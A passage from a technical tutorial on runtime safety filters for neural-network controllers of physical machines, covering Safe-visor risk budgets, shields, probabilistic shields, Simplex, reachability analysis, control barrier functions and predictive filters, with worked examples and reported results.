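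For example, suppose that each time a heavy cart is commanded to drive fast, there is a 1 per cent chance that a gust pushes it past the last point where it can stop, in which case it hits the wall one step later. The fallback never drives fast and has no risk, and η is 1 per cent. The first fast command has an estimated risk of 1 per cent, so the supervisor accepts it. If there is no gust, C₁ is still 1, because the command could not have caused an *immediate* collision. The next fast command therefore also has an estimated risk of 1 per cent, and the supervisor accepts it. After ten fast commands, the probability of a collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent.

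C₁ accounts for immediate violations but not for the chance of reaching a state from which a violation is likely. Runs that avoid such states are therefore allowed the same 1 per cent chance of violation again, although the runs that reached them have already used it up. This makes the theorem false for the rule as published. Zhong uses the same rule and proof step, and the drone version by Zhong and colleagues uses the same rule with an opponent.

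A different way of keeping accounts does give a bound for any network. For each accepted command, the supervisor calculates a charge:

charge = risk of the network's command − risk of the fallback's command

Both risks are for the same state and assume that the fallback takes over afterwards. The supervisor accepts a command only if the sum of all charges, including the new one, is at most η − v. While the fallback is in control, the expected remaining risk doesn't rise from one step to the next, because of how the recursion defines V. An accepted command raises it by at most that command's charge. The probability of a violation is therefore at most v + (η − v) = η.

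This rule uses the same tables and takes no more computing time. For the heavy cart, it accepts one fast command and rejects the rest, so the risk is exactly 1 per cent. For the three-step history in the table above, it accepts and rejects the same commands as the published rule.

Because of this flaw, the published argument doesn't prove the stated η for the wrapped motor or the wrapped drone. The bound may still hold for them, but the direct evidence for these systems is their performance in simulations and trials. The flaw doesn't affect the bounds for the fallback alone, which come directly from the recursion.

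### Requirements that a run has to fulfil

If the requirement is to reach a target, as in the two-car example, the supervisor estimates the probability of failing to reach it. As long as the run is too short for the automaton to have accepted, the estimate simplifies to

estimated risk = 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ⁺¹ S

where S is the probability of success on the abstraction if the machine executes the present command and then follows the fallback. The other factor is the accumulated effect of δ.

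This formula doesn't account for risks the network has already taken. If the network repeatedly takes a 10 per cent chance of ending in a state from which it can't succeed, an η of 10 per cent permits it every time, because the calculation starts afresh for each surviving run. After seven such risks, the success rate is only 48 per cent if δ is 0. The charging rule works here too, if it counts the amount by which each command lowers the guaranteed probability of success.

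### The motor study

Zhong and colleagues tested the published rule in simulation on the electric motor with the two-band speed requirement. The controller chooses a voltage every 0.02 seconds for seven minutes, or 21,000 steps. The motor starts at 2π radians per second, inside the inner band, so the stricter limits of 1.75π and 2.25π apply from the start. The tolerated risk η is 0.001.

The neural network learned to follow a target speed through deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method for continuous commands. The target was 2.1π radians per second for most of the run, but 1.78π from step 10,000 to step 12,500. The lower target is permitted but only 0.094 radians per second above the lower limit. This margin is smaller than ε (0.1138), so an abstract speed exactly on target would count as a possible violation.

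| Result over 100,000 simulated runs | Value |
|---|---|
| Runs that met the requirement, network alone | 0% |
| Runs that met the requirement, network in the wrapper | 100% |
| Runs that met the requirement, fallback alone | 100% |
| Share of the network's commands accepted | 84.73% |
| Average time for a check | 0.38 ms |

No violations occurred in 100,000 runs, which puts the risk for this network on this model below about 0.003 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, far below the 0.1 per cent allowed. But this result is weak evidence about a different network, which might use more of the supervisor's budget.

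The supervisor rejected about 3,200 commands in an average run. The period with the low target lasted 2,500 steps, so it could account for most of the rejections, though the study doesn't report when they occurred. If it did, the network was in control almost all the time when its task was easy but rarely when the target was close to the limit, a difference that an average acceptance rate can't show.

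Over this horizon, a δ of about 5 in 100 million would use up all of η, but the motor's δ is exactly 0.

The average check, run in MATLAB on a desktop processor, took less than 2 per cent of the 20 milliseconds available per step. A designer also needs to know the longest time a check can take, because a late command may be as bad as a wrong one. The fallback's command is ready before the tests begin, so the wrapper can send it whenever a check runs late.

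The table below gives the full results of the grid comparison mentioned earlier, with 10,000 simulated runs for each grid. The last column shows the width of the stricter speed band after subtracting ε from both sides. Before the subtraction, the width is 1.57 radians per second.

| Grid | States | ε | Time per check | Speed band left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 101 | 0.502 | 0.24 ms | 0.57 |
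| 20 × 20 | 401 | 0.230 | 0.26 ms | 1.11 |
| 30 × 30 | 901 | 0.152 | 0.32 ms | 1.27 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,601 | 0.114 | 0.38 ms | 1.34 |
| 50 × 50 | 2,501 | 0.091 | 0.44 ms | 1.39 |
| 60 × 60 | 3,601 | 0.076 | 0.50 ms | 1.42 |

Most of the checking time on the coarsest grid is fixed overhead, and each additional thousand states adds less than 0.1 milliseconds. However, the benefit of refining the grid shrinks faster than the added checking time. Going from 10 to 20 intervals per axis nearly doubles the usable speed band, while going from 50 to 60 adds only 2 per cent. For this motor, the memory needed for the transition matrix is more likely to limit a finer grid than the checking time is.

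### What a low acceptance rate can mean

The most obvious explanation for a low acceptance rate is a bad network. In the 2019 experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the supervisor accepted 19 per cent of the commands to leave the heater off and 8.5 per cent of the traffic light controller's commands. These low rates were appropriate because both controllers failed in every run without the wrapper.

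The wrapper can also reject commands from a good network. To find the cause, the designer should log which test each rejected command failed, along with the gap between the two systems and the values of C₁ and C₂.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The matching test fails, and the closest abstract command is the largest or smallest one | The abstraction can't follow the network's stronger commands | Widen the range of abstract commands |
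| The matching test fails, and the best match would lie between two abstract commands | The abstract commands are too far apart | Add more of them |
| The risk test fails while C₁ is still close to 1 | The command is dangerous, or the bound is too pessimistic | Simulate the rejected command |
| The risk test fails after C₁ has fallen close to 1 − η | Earlier steps have used up the budget | Limit how much the network may spend in each part of the run |

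After widening the range of abstract commands, the designer has to repeat the search for the relation, and ε may grow because the interface has less room for corrections.

To check whether a rejected command was dangerous or the bound was just pessimistic, the designer can start many simulations from the logged state, apply the command once and let the fallback finish each run. If violations occur at a rate of about 1 − C₂, the rejection was justified. If they are much rarer, the pessimism may come from ε, δ or the assumption of a worst-case opponent, and the designer can repeat the recursion, removing one of these at a time. The cause can also be an η too close to v, which leaves even a very good network almost no budget.

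Another useful check is to replace the network with a simple, cautious controller. The fallback's commands always pass the matching test because the interface produces them from an abstract command. If a controller that behaves much like the fallback still has a low acceptance rate, the problem is in the wrapper's design, and retraining the network won't solve it.

A rate that is high in simulation but low on the real machine suggests that the model doesn't describe the machine well. For the drone, the rate fell from over 92 per cent in simulation to between 2.5 and 8 per cent in the hardware trials. Zhong and colleagues suspect that this happened because the network was trained in calm air, but a mismatch between the model and the machine can also affect the supervisor, whose estimates assume the modelled noise. The designer should therefore compare the measured noise with the model before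 changing either the network or η.

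## Shields computed on a discrete model

The Safe-visor supervisor recalculates the risk at every step. A shield does most of its computation before the machine starts, by listing the acceptable commands (called "actions" in papers on shielding) for each state of a discrete model. A classical shield uses no probabilities. It blocks a command if the worst events the model allows could then lead to a violation, whatever commands follow.

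### The safety game

The designer starts with a discrete model and a safety requirement. The requirement is usually written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. For example, G(level > 0) means that a tank never runs dry. An automaton tracks any past events the requirement depends on, as in the motor example. Combining the automaton with the model turns the requirement into a set of forbidden states.

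The designer then treats control as a game. The controller picks an action, and an opponent picks any next state that the model allows for it. The controller wins if the game never enters a forbidden state. The states from which it can always win form the winning region, which the following computation finds:

W₀ = all states that are not forbidden

Wₖ₊₁ = all states in Wₖ with at least one action that cannot lead outside Wₖ

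The computation reaches a fixed point and stops when a round removes no states. This always happens on a finite model, because every earlier round removes at least one state.

Suppose a robot is on a flat roof divided into a grid with three rows, A to C from north to south, and four columns, 1 to 4 from west to east. At each step, the robot can stay or move one cell north or south. The wind may then push it one cell east. The robot falls if it crosses the north, south or east edge. A wall along the east side of cell A3 stops the wind from pushing it out of that cell.

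Round 1 removes A4, B4 and C4, because the wind can push the robot off the roof from there whatever it does. Round 2 removes C3, where staying could lead to C4 and moving north could lead to B4. B3 survives because the robot can move north into the shelter of the wall. Round 3 removes nothing, so the other eight cells are the winning region. The shield keeps every action that can't lead out of it:

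| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | stay, south | stay, south | stay | none |
| Row B | north, stay, south | north, stay | north | none |
| Row C | north, stay | north | none | none |

A simpler monitor that checked only one step ahead would let the robot enter C3, because from there it can stay or move north without falling at the next step. The shield even blocks a move south from B2, because the wind could carry the robot on from C2 to C3.

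*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example with a water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out whether it is open or closed. Once switched, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. In the discrete model, the level has to stay between 1 and 99 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so the shield doesn't let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds without inflow can drain 3 litres, so the shield doesn't let the valve close when the level is below 4 litres. The full game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

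### Permissiveness and interference

For any safety requirement that a controller can meet, each state has one largest set of acceptable actions. A controller that offers this set is maximally permissive, meaning that it allows every action that any other safe controller allows in the same state (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*). The table for the roof is maximally permissive.

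The matching property for a shield that overrides actions is minimal interference, which means that the shield overrides an action only if some disturbance could otherwise take the system out of the winning region. Corsi and colleagues prove that a shield has this property if it passes every action in the maximally permissive set and replaces any other action with one from the set. The theorem allows any replacement from the set. They choose the one closest to the original action, but note that finding the best replacement is still an open problem.

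Requirements to reach something have no maximally permissive controller in general. If the robot must eventually reach A3, it may wait in A1 for any finite number of steps, but a controller that always allows waiting also allows the robot to wait forever. *Follow the STARs* (2025) develops shields for such requirements using strategy templates, which describe many successful strategies at once.

### Before or after the choice

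Bloem and colleagues designed the first shields for hardware. Alshiekh and colleagues brought them to reinforcement learning and described two places for the shield. A preemptive shield acts before the learner chooses, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield acts after the learner chooses and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

Preemptive and post-posed shields use the same winning region and give the same guarantee, but a preemptive shield needs a learner that can accept a changing list of actions. A post-posed shield also works with a finished network that can't be modified, so it is the natural choice for a wrapper. If the network can rank several actions, the shield can send the highest-ranked safe one. Either shield has to stay in place after training, since the network may have come to rely on it.

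Corsi and colleagues use the similar terms "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" for something else, namely shielding during training and shielding during deployment.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the video game *Seaquest* and the water tank. In the driving simulation, the shield received only information about which of the car's sides was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car never crashed with the shield, while a car without one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out. The network's only input was the screen, but the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. The experiment therefore shows that a shield can protect a network that works from images, provided the shield has reliable measurements.

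### Probabilistic shields

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If the model includes a tiny chance of failure everywhere, the winning region is empty.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead. They compute the risk of a violation after each action, assuming that the safest actions follow, and allow an action if

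θ × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action

They call the threshold δ, but it is unrelated to the δ of the approximate probabilistic relation. With a θ of 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. At least one action always passes, whereas a fixed limit on the risk could rule out every action.

This rule doesn't limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can take either a safe action or one with a 10 per cent chance of failure. In the third, a 10 per cent chance of failure is unavoidable. Taking the risky action in the first state and the safe one in the second gives a total risk of 19 per cent. That is less than twice the minimum of 10 per cent, so a shield with a θ of 0.5 allows the risky action. The same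 comparison applies in the second state, so the shield allows the risky action there too. A controller that takes both risky actions fails 27.1 per cent of the time.

Jansen and colleagues also look only ten steps ahead. In their version of Pac-Man, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent in a small maze with one ghost. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four the player never won. Ten steps were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

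### Why a limit on total risk has a price

Heck and colleagues prove that when the limit on the probability of a violation is strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can in general guarantee the limit without altering some safe controllers. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room it can take a harmless action or a reckless one that always causes a violation, and the limit is 50 per cent. A controller that is reckless in only one of the rooms meets the limit, whichever room it is, but one that is reckless in both always causes a violation.

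When the robot is in one room, the shield has no information about what the network would have done in the other. If it allows the reckless action in both rooms, the third network fails every time. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a network that would have met the limit.

The charging rule proposed earlier for the Safe-visor supervisor guarantees the limit, but it blocks the reckless action in both rooms. The "optimistic" shield of Heck and colleagues keeps a similar total but multiplies each charge by the probability of the path taken so far. Each reckless action then adds 0.5 to the total instead of 1, so the shield allows it in both rooms. Adding this weighting to make a supervisor less strict therefore removes the guarantee.

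Heck and colleagues also build shields from logs of the actions the network attempted. They start with only the safest actions and add one logged action at a time, together with the history that led to it, as long as the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The next table shows their results for controllers that pursue reward and ignore safety, with each entry giving the risk, then the share of actions the shield allowed.

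| Task | Limit | No shield | Classical shield | Additive threshold | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Drone, smaller map | 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Drone, larger map | 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% |

The additive threshold modifies Jansen and colleagues' rule to limit the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. It had no effect in the first two tasks but worked very well in the third. The shields built from logs met the limit in all three tasks.

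A shield of this kind can keep learning from the system's runs, but it can only be updated between them. Heck and colleagues show that updating it after every step allows unsafe controllers, even if each updated shield is safe on its own. In the two-room example, a run that enters either room would add permission for the reckless action in that room.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a shielded model in which every memoryless controller, which considers only the current state, keeps the total risk within the limit. Any learning algorithm that produces such controllers can train on this model.

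### When the discrete model is only approximate

A classical shield's guarantee holds as long as the model includes everything that can happen, even if its probabilities are wrong. Extra possibilities only make the shield stricter. If the model leaves something out, the guarantee fails, and the failure is easy to miss. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, an event that the model rules out counts as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. After such an event, the shield stops blocking actions, even though the event has shown that the model is wrong. The wrapper should therefore treat the event as an alarm and hand control to a fallback.

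A probabilistic shield also depends on the accuracy of the model's transition probabilities. Jansen and colleagues say they use a short horizon partly because model errors grow over time. The coupling argument used earlier for δ shows that if the model misplaces up to 1 per cent of the probability at each step, a ten-step risk can be wrong by almost 10 percentage points.

Errors can grow in the same way when the shield uses learned estimates of risk. *ProSh* (2025) limits the expected cost of violations to d, with later costs discounted by a factor γ. If the learned values are wrong by at most Δ, the guaranteed limit becomes d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, Δ = 0.001 adds 0.102 to the limit.

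### Continuous systems

To shield a continuous system, the designer divides its states into cells, so that each state belongs to exactly one cell, and connects the cells to the system by a feedback refinement relation. For every cell and action, the discrete model must list every cell the system could reach from any point in the starting cell under any disturbance in a given range.

As with an interval model, the wrapper only has to look up the cell containing the real state, and it sends the chosen action to the machine unchanged. Calbert and colleagues point out that the resulting controller can't make finer corrections within a cell, because it has to use the same command throughout. The model also covers only finitely many commands, so the wrapper has to replace any other command from the network with one of those.

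Suppose a cart moves by the commanded distance plus a disturbance of at most 0.02 in either direction, and there is a wall at 1. From the cell between 0.8 and 0.9, a command of 0.1 could take the cart as far as 1.02, so the shield blocks it. From 0.81, the same command would take the cart no further than 0.93, and the cart could easily back away from there. The shield still blocks this harmless command because the model has a single entry for the whole cell.

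The shield is therefore maximally permissive only for the abstraction. Corsi and colleagues add that the method may find no controller even if one exists, and that the exact problem is in general undecidable for nonlinear systems.

### Requirements that change during the run

A robot exploring an unknown building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one changes the safety requirement. Computing a new shield from scratch takes time. Preparing one in advance for every arrangement of obstacles is impossible, because if the robot can see 400 cells and each may be blocked, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

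Corsi and colleagues prepare one shield for each cell that may be blocked. During the run, they keep only the actions allowed by all the shields for the obstacles in view. This can leave a state without any action, for example if one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. They therefore repeat the fixed-point computation to remove such states and any others from which the robot might be forced into them. This is faster than starting from scratch because most of the unsafe actions are already gone.

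They tested the method on a simulated vehicle with three state variables:

| Cell width in position | Preparation before the run |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 min 12 s |
| 0.08 | 7 min 15 s |
| 0.06 | 19 min |

Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new one. But the vehicle's model has a time step of a tenth of a second, so the slower updates would arrive many steps late on a real vehicle.

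Changing shields is also risky because the robot may be in a state that the new shield can't handle. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle and keep the old shield until the new one covers the robot's current state. They prove that the robot then always has a safe action, provided the obstacles don't move.

### When the state is uncertain

If the system's exact state is unknown, a shield can track every state consistent with the observations so far and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. On the roof, a robot that might be in either A3 or B3 has no safe action, because it must stay put if it is in A3 and move north if it is in B3. A shield computed on individual states would not prevent this situation, since both cells are in the winning region, so the designer has to solve the game on sets of states. Even the roof's 12 cells form 4,095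 non-empty sets.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, reduce the computation by dividing the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a map, and computing a shield for each. Each computation also includes the neighbouring states that the robot could enter next. This let them shield environments a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle. The method requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely each one is.

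Listing possible states works badly if a camera-based network occasionally mistakes any state for any other, because the list soon includes every state. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use labelled data to estimate a range for the probability of each mistake. During the run, their shield calculates a range for the probability of being in each state, and allows an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability β, even in the worst case within these ranges.

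In one example, the probability that the system is in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a reading that it produces 70 to 90 per cent of the time in state 1 and 20 to 40 per cent of the time in state 2. This raises the probability of state 1 to between 0.54 and 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it when β is 0.5 and blocks it when β is 0.6. The version of the shield with a proof works only on the smaller models tested. A faster version based on sampling handles larger models but has no proof.

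### Choosing between a shield and the ε and δ method

A classical shield is the better choice if the system is already discrete, as in traffic signals or warehouse routing, or if it has only a few continuous variables and bounded disturbances. Its guarantee has no time limit, because a system that never leaves the winning region stays safe as long as the model holds. The shield also has no risk budget for the network to use up.

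The ε and δ method suits systems with too many variables for a grid, since it can drop some of them and account for the error. It also handles Gaussian noise, for which a classical shield would find no safe action. A designer can still use a shield with such noise by treating it as bounded and adding the probability that it exceeds the bound to the probability of failure. With a bound of five standard deviations and a single source of noise, this adds about 0.03 per cent over the drone's 600 steps. But the shield must then withstand noise of that size at every step, which may leave no winning region.

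### Signs that no safe action is left

During design, the first sign of a problem is that the starting state is missing from the winning region. The round that removed it shows how soon a violation could happen. In the roof example, round 2 removed C3, so a robot there can fall within two steps. If a late round removed the starting state, a small change to the model or the requirement may bring it back.

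A classical shield that starts in the winning region always has at least one allowed action at runtime. If it ever has none, the model or the measured state is wrong, or the requirement has changed.

With probabilistic shields, a lack of safe actions can go unnoticed. When no action is safe enough, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the actions closest to the safest one, so the list of allowed actions is never empty, even if every action on it is dangerous. The wrapper should log the risk of the safest action at every step and raise an alarm when it exceeds a set limit.

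A shield can also leave a single safe action that achieves nothing. In A3, the shield only allows the robot to stay where it is, so the robot won't fall but will never finish its task. Corsi and colleagues saw their simulated robot get stuck in some runs, which they call a known problem in shielding. In a log, this appears as a long series of overridden commands while the machine's position hardly changes.

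## Filters computed on a continuous model

Shields and Safe-visor supervisors both rely on a finite model that covers every state the machine may visit. Five other methods work directly from the machine's equations. They usually guarantee that no violation ever happens, which is stronger than a probabilistic guarantee, but only for disturbances of limited size.

One example can illustrate all five. A cart is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at v metres per second. The command u is the cart's acceleration towards the wall, between −2 and 2 metres per second squared. Unlike the carts in earlier sections, this one has inertia, so it can be clear of the wall and still be certain to hit it. Under full braking it needs v²/4 metres to stop, so at 2 metres per second it needs 1 metre.

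### Simplex: switching to a controller that can recover

In the Simplex architecture, the designer chooses a verified controller and finds its recovery region, a set of states from which that controller provably recovers the machine without violating the requirement. At each step, the supervisor checks whether the machine could leave this region before the next check. If it could, the verified controller takes over until the machine has recovered. As long as the model holds, the machine never violates the requirement, whatever the network commands.

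The classical way to find the region uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases while the verified controller is running, like the energy of a swing with friction. Suppose the cart's verified controller is designed to stop it 1 metre from the wall, using u = (d − 1) − v. The quantity (d − 1)² + v² then falls at the rate 2v². If it is at most 1 when the controller takes over, it stays at most 1, so d never drops below 0.

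This region is a circle in the plane of d and v, and it is much too small. At 1 metre from the wall it allows a speed of 1, although the brakes could stop the cart in time from a speed of 2. It also excludes a cart standing still 2.5 metres from the wall, because the circle extends only from the wall to 2 metres away. The supervisor would take control from the network there unnecessarily. This is the typical weakness of Simplex, and Zhong and colleagues say such elliptical regions are usually very conservative.

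Several groups have enlarged the region. Yang, Islam and colleagues find it with barrier certificates, which prove safety much as Lyapunov functions do but don't require the machine to settle anywhere. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) start from a small region of the classical kind. They compute where the verified controller leads from the surrounding states and add those from which it provably reaches the small region. They repeat this for different operating conditions and for several verified controllers, so the supervisor can use whichever region suits the current conditions.

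They tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to follow a path, using a network trained by imitation as the unverified controller. The robot stayed safe in simulations with injected faults, and the architecture also protected it on real hardware. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. Since the worst case is almost 150 times the average, a system designed around the average could miss a deadline.

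Some architectures avoid sudden switches between the network and the verified controller by mixing their commands, giving the verified controller more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands can cancel each other out. If the network steers left around a post and the verified controller steers right, the average of the two leads straight into the post.

### Reachability: switching at the last moment

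The largest possible recovery region contains every state from which some controller can still avoid a violation. For the cart, this is every state with d ≥ v²/4. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes this set for general nonlinear equations by working backwards from the forbidden states. It assigns each state a value:

V(x) = the smallest future distance from the forbidden states, if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst

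The safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0. At run time, the filter passes any command while the machine is inside this set, and applies the best command at the boundary. This keeps the machine safe as long as the disturbance stays within its assumed limits.

If a slope or a gust can accelerate the cart towards the wall by up to 0.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance at 2 metres per second grows from 1 metre to 1.33 metres. The filter must also allow for the time between commands. At ten commands a second, and with no slope or gust, full acceleration for one step moves the cart 0.21 metres forward and raises its speed to 2.2 metres per second, from which it needs another 1.21 metres to stop. The filter can therefore allow full acceleration only when the cart is at least 1.42 metres from the wall.

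The method uses a grid only to store the function V. In *FaSTrack*, described below, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) computed such a function for five variables on about 55 million grid points, which took 23 hours and 2 GB of memory. A full transition matrix for that many cells would take about 24 million GB per command. The stored values are approximate, so the designer has to add a small margin for numerical error. Chen and colleagues consider five variables the limit of what is tractable.

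Waiting until the last moment also leaves no room for an error in the model. If the brakes are 10 per cent weaker than expected, a cart moving at 2 metres per second that starts braking exactly 1 metre from the wall hits it at 0.63 metres per second.

### Control barrier functions: changing the command as little as possible

A control barrier function reduces sudden interventions by slowing the approach to danger. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and requires that

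rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall. It can never fall faster than h(0)e^(−αt), so it stays positive. At every step, the filter chooses the command closest to the network's that satisfies this inequality.

For the cart, a suitable function is h = d − v²/4, the distance left over after an emergency stop. While the cart approaches the wall, h changes at the rate −v − uv/2, so the inequality becomes

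u ≤ −2 + 2αh/v

At a speed of 2, the largest command the filter allows is as follows:

| Distance from the wall | h | Limit with α = 1 | Limit with α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 m | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1.25 m | 0.25 | −1.75 | −1 |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose the network commands 1.5 at a distance of 2 metres. With α = 4, the filter passes this command unchanged. With α = 1, the filter replaces it with −1, so the cart is already braking at half strength. With a small α, the filter intervenes early and gently, while with a large α it passes the network's commands unchanged for longer and then brakes harder.

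In discrete time, the condition is h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), with α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, it requires only that the next state be safe. If h describes the largest safe set, this is the same rule that a reachability filter uses. Schoellig and colleagues note that a reachability value function can serve as h, so a designer can compute the safe set by reachability analysis and filter with this condition.

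The difficult part is finding h. The distance d alone does not work, because the command has no immediate effect on it. Choosing h = d − v/2, to keep the cart at least half a second from the wall, does not work either. At h = 0, the inequality becomes u ≤ −2v, which no command can satisfy at speeds above 1 because the cart cannot brake that hard. For example, at a speed of 3 and a distance of 1.5 metres, h is still 0, but the cart needs 2.25 metres to stop and is certain to crash.

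Conflicting constraints can cause the same failure. Jäger and colleagues describe another problem near the boundary, where small fluctuations in the state switch the constraint on and off. The commands then jump back and forth, which wears out the actuators.

The filter needs little computation at run time when the command enters the equations linearly, as it does for the cart. It then solves a small quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, for which fast solvers exist. Other machines may need a nonconvex program, whose solution time is harder to bound.

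### Predictive safety filters: looking for a safe plan

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a large safe set in advance. At every step, it searches for a plan of T commands that starts as close as possible to the network's command, obeys all limits and ends in a terminal set. This is a small set of states in which a simple verified controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely:

minimise ‖u₀ − network's command‖²

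subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) and g(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for i from 0 to T − 1, with x_T in the terminal set

Here f is the model and g expresses the limits on states and commands. The filter sends only the first command of its plan and then solves the problem again. If it finds a plan once, it can always find one later, because the rest of the old plan, followed by a command from the terminal controller, is a valid plan for the next step. This argument assumes an exact model. Robust versions tighten the limits so that the argument also holds under bounded disturbances.

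The horizon T determines how much the filter restricts the network. Suppose the cart's plan has ten steps of a tenth of a second, and the terminal set contains only standstill. After the network's command, nine steps are left for braking, and each can reduce the speed by 0.2, so the cart can never go faster than 1.8, even with 100 metres of free space ahead. Twenty steps would raise this limit to 3.8 but double the number of commands the filter has to optimise. A larger terminal set would also help but require more work beforehand.

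The filter typically fails because the solver finds no plan or takes too long. If an unexpected push has moved the machine to a state from which no plan exists, continuing with the previous plan may be the best option. Another option is to let the solver break the limits at a high penalty. Schoellig and colleagues note that, for convex problems with a large enough linear penalty, the solver breaks the limits only when no plan could have avoided it. The filter then always returns a command, but the command is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

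Model predictive shielding is a variant that needs less computation. It simulates the network's command followed by a fixed fallback controller, instead of optimising a plan. It rejects the command if the fallback fails in the simulation, even if a different plan would have worked.

### Filters that are themselves learned

A model-based predictive filter for a linear machine solves a quadratic program with constraints of the form Hy + b ≥ 0, where y contains the planned commands. H and b normally follow from the model, but Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) learn them in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*. They keep the program's structure, make b a linear function of the state, and tune the parameters by reinforcement learning, with penalties for violations and for changing the proposed command. The filter runs a fixed number of solver iterations, such as ten, so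 its computing time is predictable.

One test used a simulated cart balancing a pole. The proposed commands came from a standard controller with added noise. The next table shows the share of time steps with a violation. "Hold" means keeping the system at a fixed point, and "follow" means tracking a moving target that reaches the edge of the safe region. The numbers 5 and 8 are the mean values of the noise.

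| Filter | Hold, 5 | Hold, 8 | Follow, 5 | Follow, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 85.3% | 23.3% | 97.3% |
| Model-based predictive filter | 0% | no solution | 68.1% | no solution |
| Ordinary neural network | 7.4% | 9.6% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Learned quadratic program | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The learned program also needed about 36 times fewer arithmetic operations per step than the model-based filter. In one of the four tests, the model-based filter did worse than no filter at all. Yin and colleagues blame its short planning horizon, but its linearised equations also put it at a disadvantage because the simulated cart was nonlinear. The tests added noise only to the proposed commands and included no physical disturbances. Each result comes from 100 runs, so even a result with no violations can rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent per run.

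Yin and colleagues prove that the learned filter is safe if an optimisation problem has a minimum of at least zero. The problem is to find the pair of safe state and proposed command that would take the next state furthest outside the safe set. Solving it exactly is hard, but a standard relaxation gives a lower bound on the minimum, and a bound of at least zero is enough to prove safety.

The theorem assumes that the machine is linear and that the filter solves its program exactly. It also assumes that the learned program always has a solution, because the search leaves out any state where it has none. Computing the certificate requires a model to predict the next state, although training does not. The paper reports no computed certificate for the trained filters, so only tests support the zeros in the table.

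A designer can also learn the barrier function instead of the filter. Schoellig and colleagues list FOSSIL, a tool that represents barrier certificates as neural networks and formally verifies each candidate. This verifies the function that the guarantee depends on, so nobody needs to trust the training.

### Layered control: planning with a margin for tracking error

The remaining method is the most similar to the ε and δ method. A planner uses a simple model of the machine, and a tracking controller makes the real machine follow the plan. The planner uses a proven bound on the distance between the real machine and the plan as its margin from every obstacle, just as the fallback uses ε.

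*FaSTrack* (2017) introduced a way to compute this distance, which Chen and colleagues later generalised. They treat tracking as a chase. The full model tries to stay close to the simple one, while the simple one tries to escape and the disturbance helps it. For a relative state r, the value of this game is

V(r) = the largest future tracking error, if the full model does its best and the other two do their worst

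The smallest value of V gives the tracking error bound. The bound is valid for every plan, just as ε is valid for every abstract command, because it assumes the worst case, in which the planner moves to maximize the tracking error. If disturbances stay within the assumed limits, the error is certain to stay within the bound, so δ is zero.

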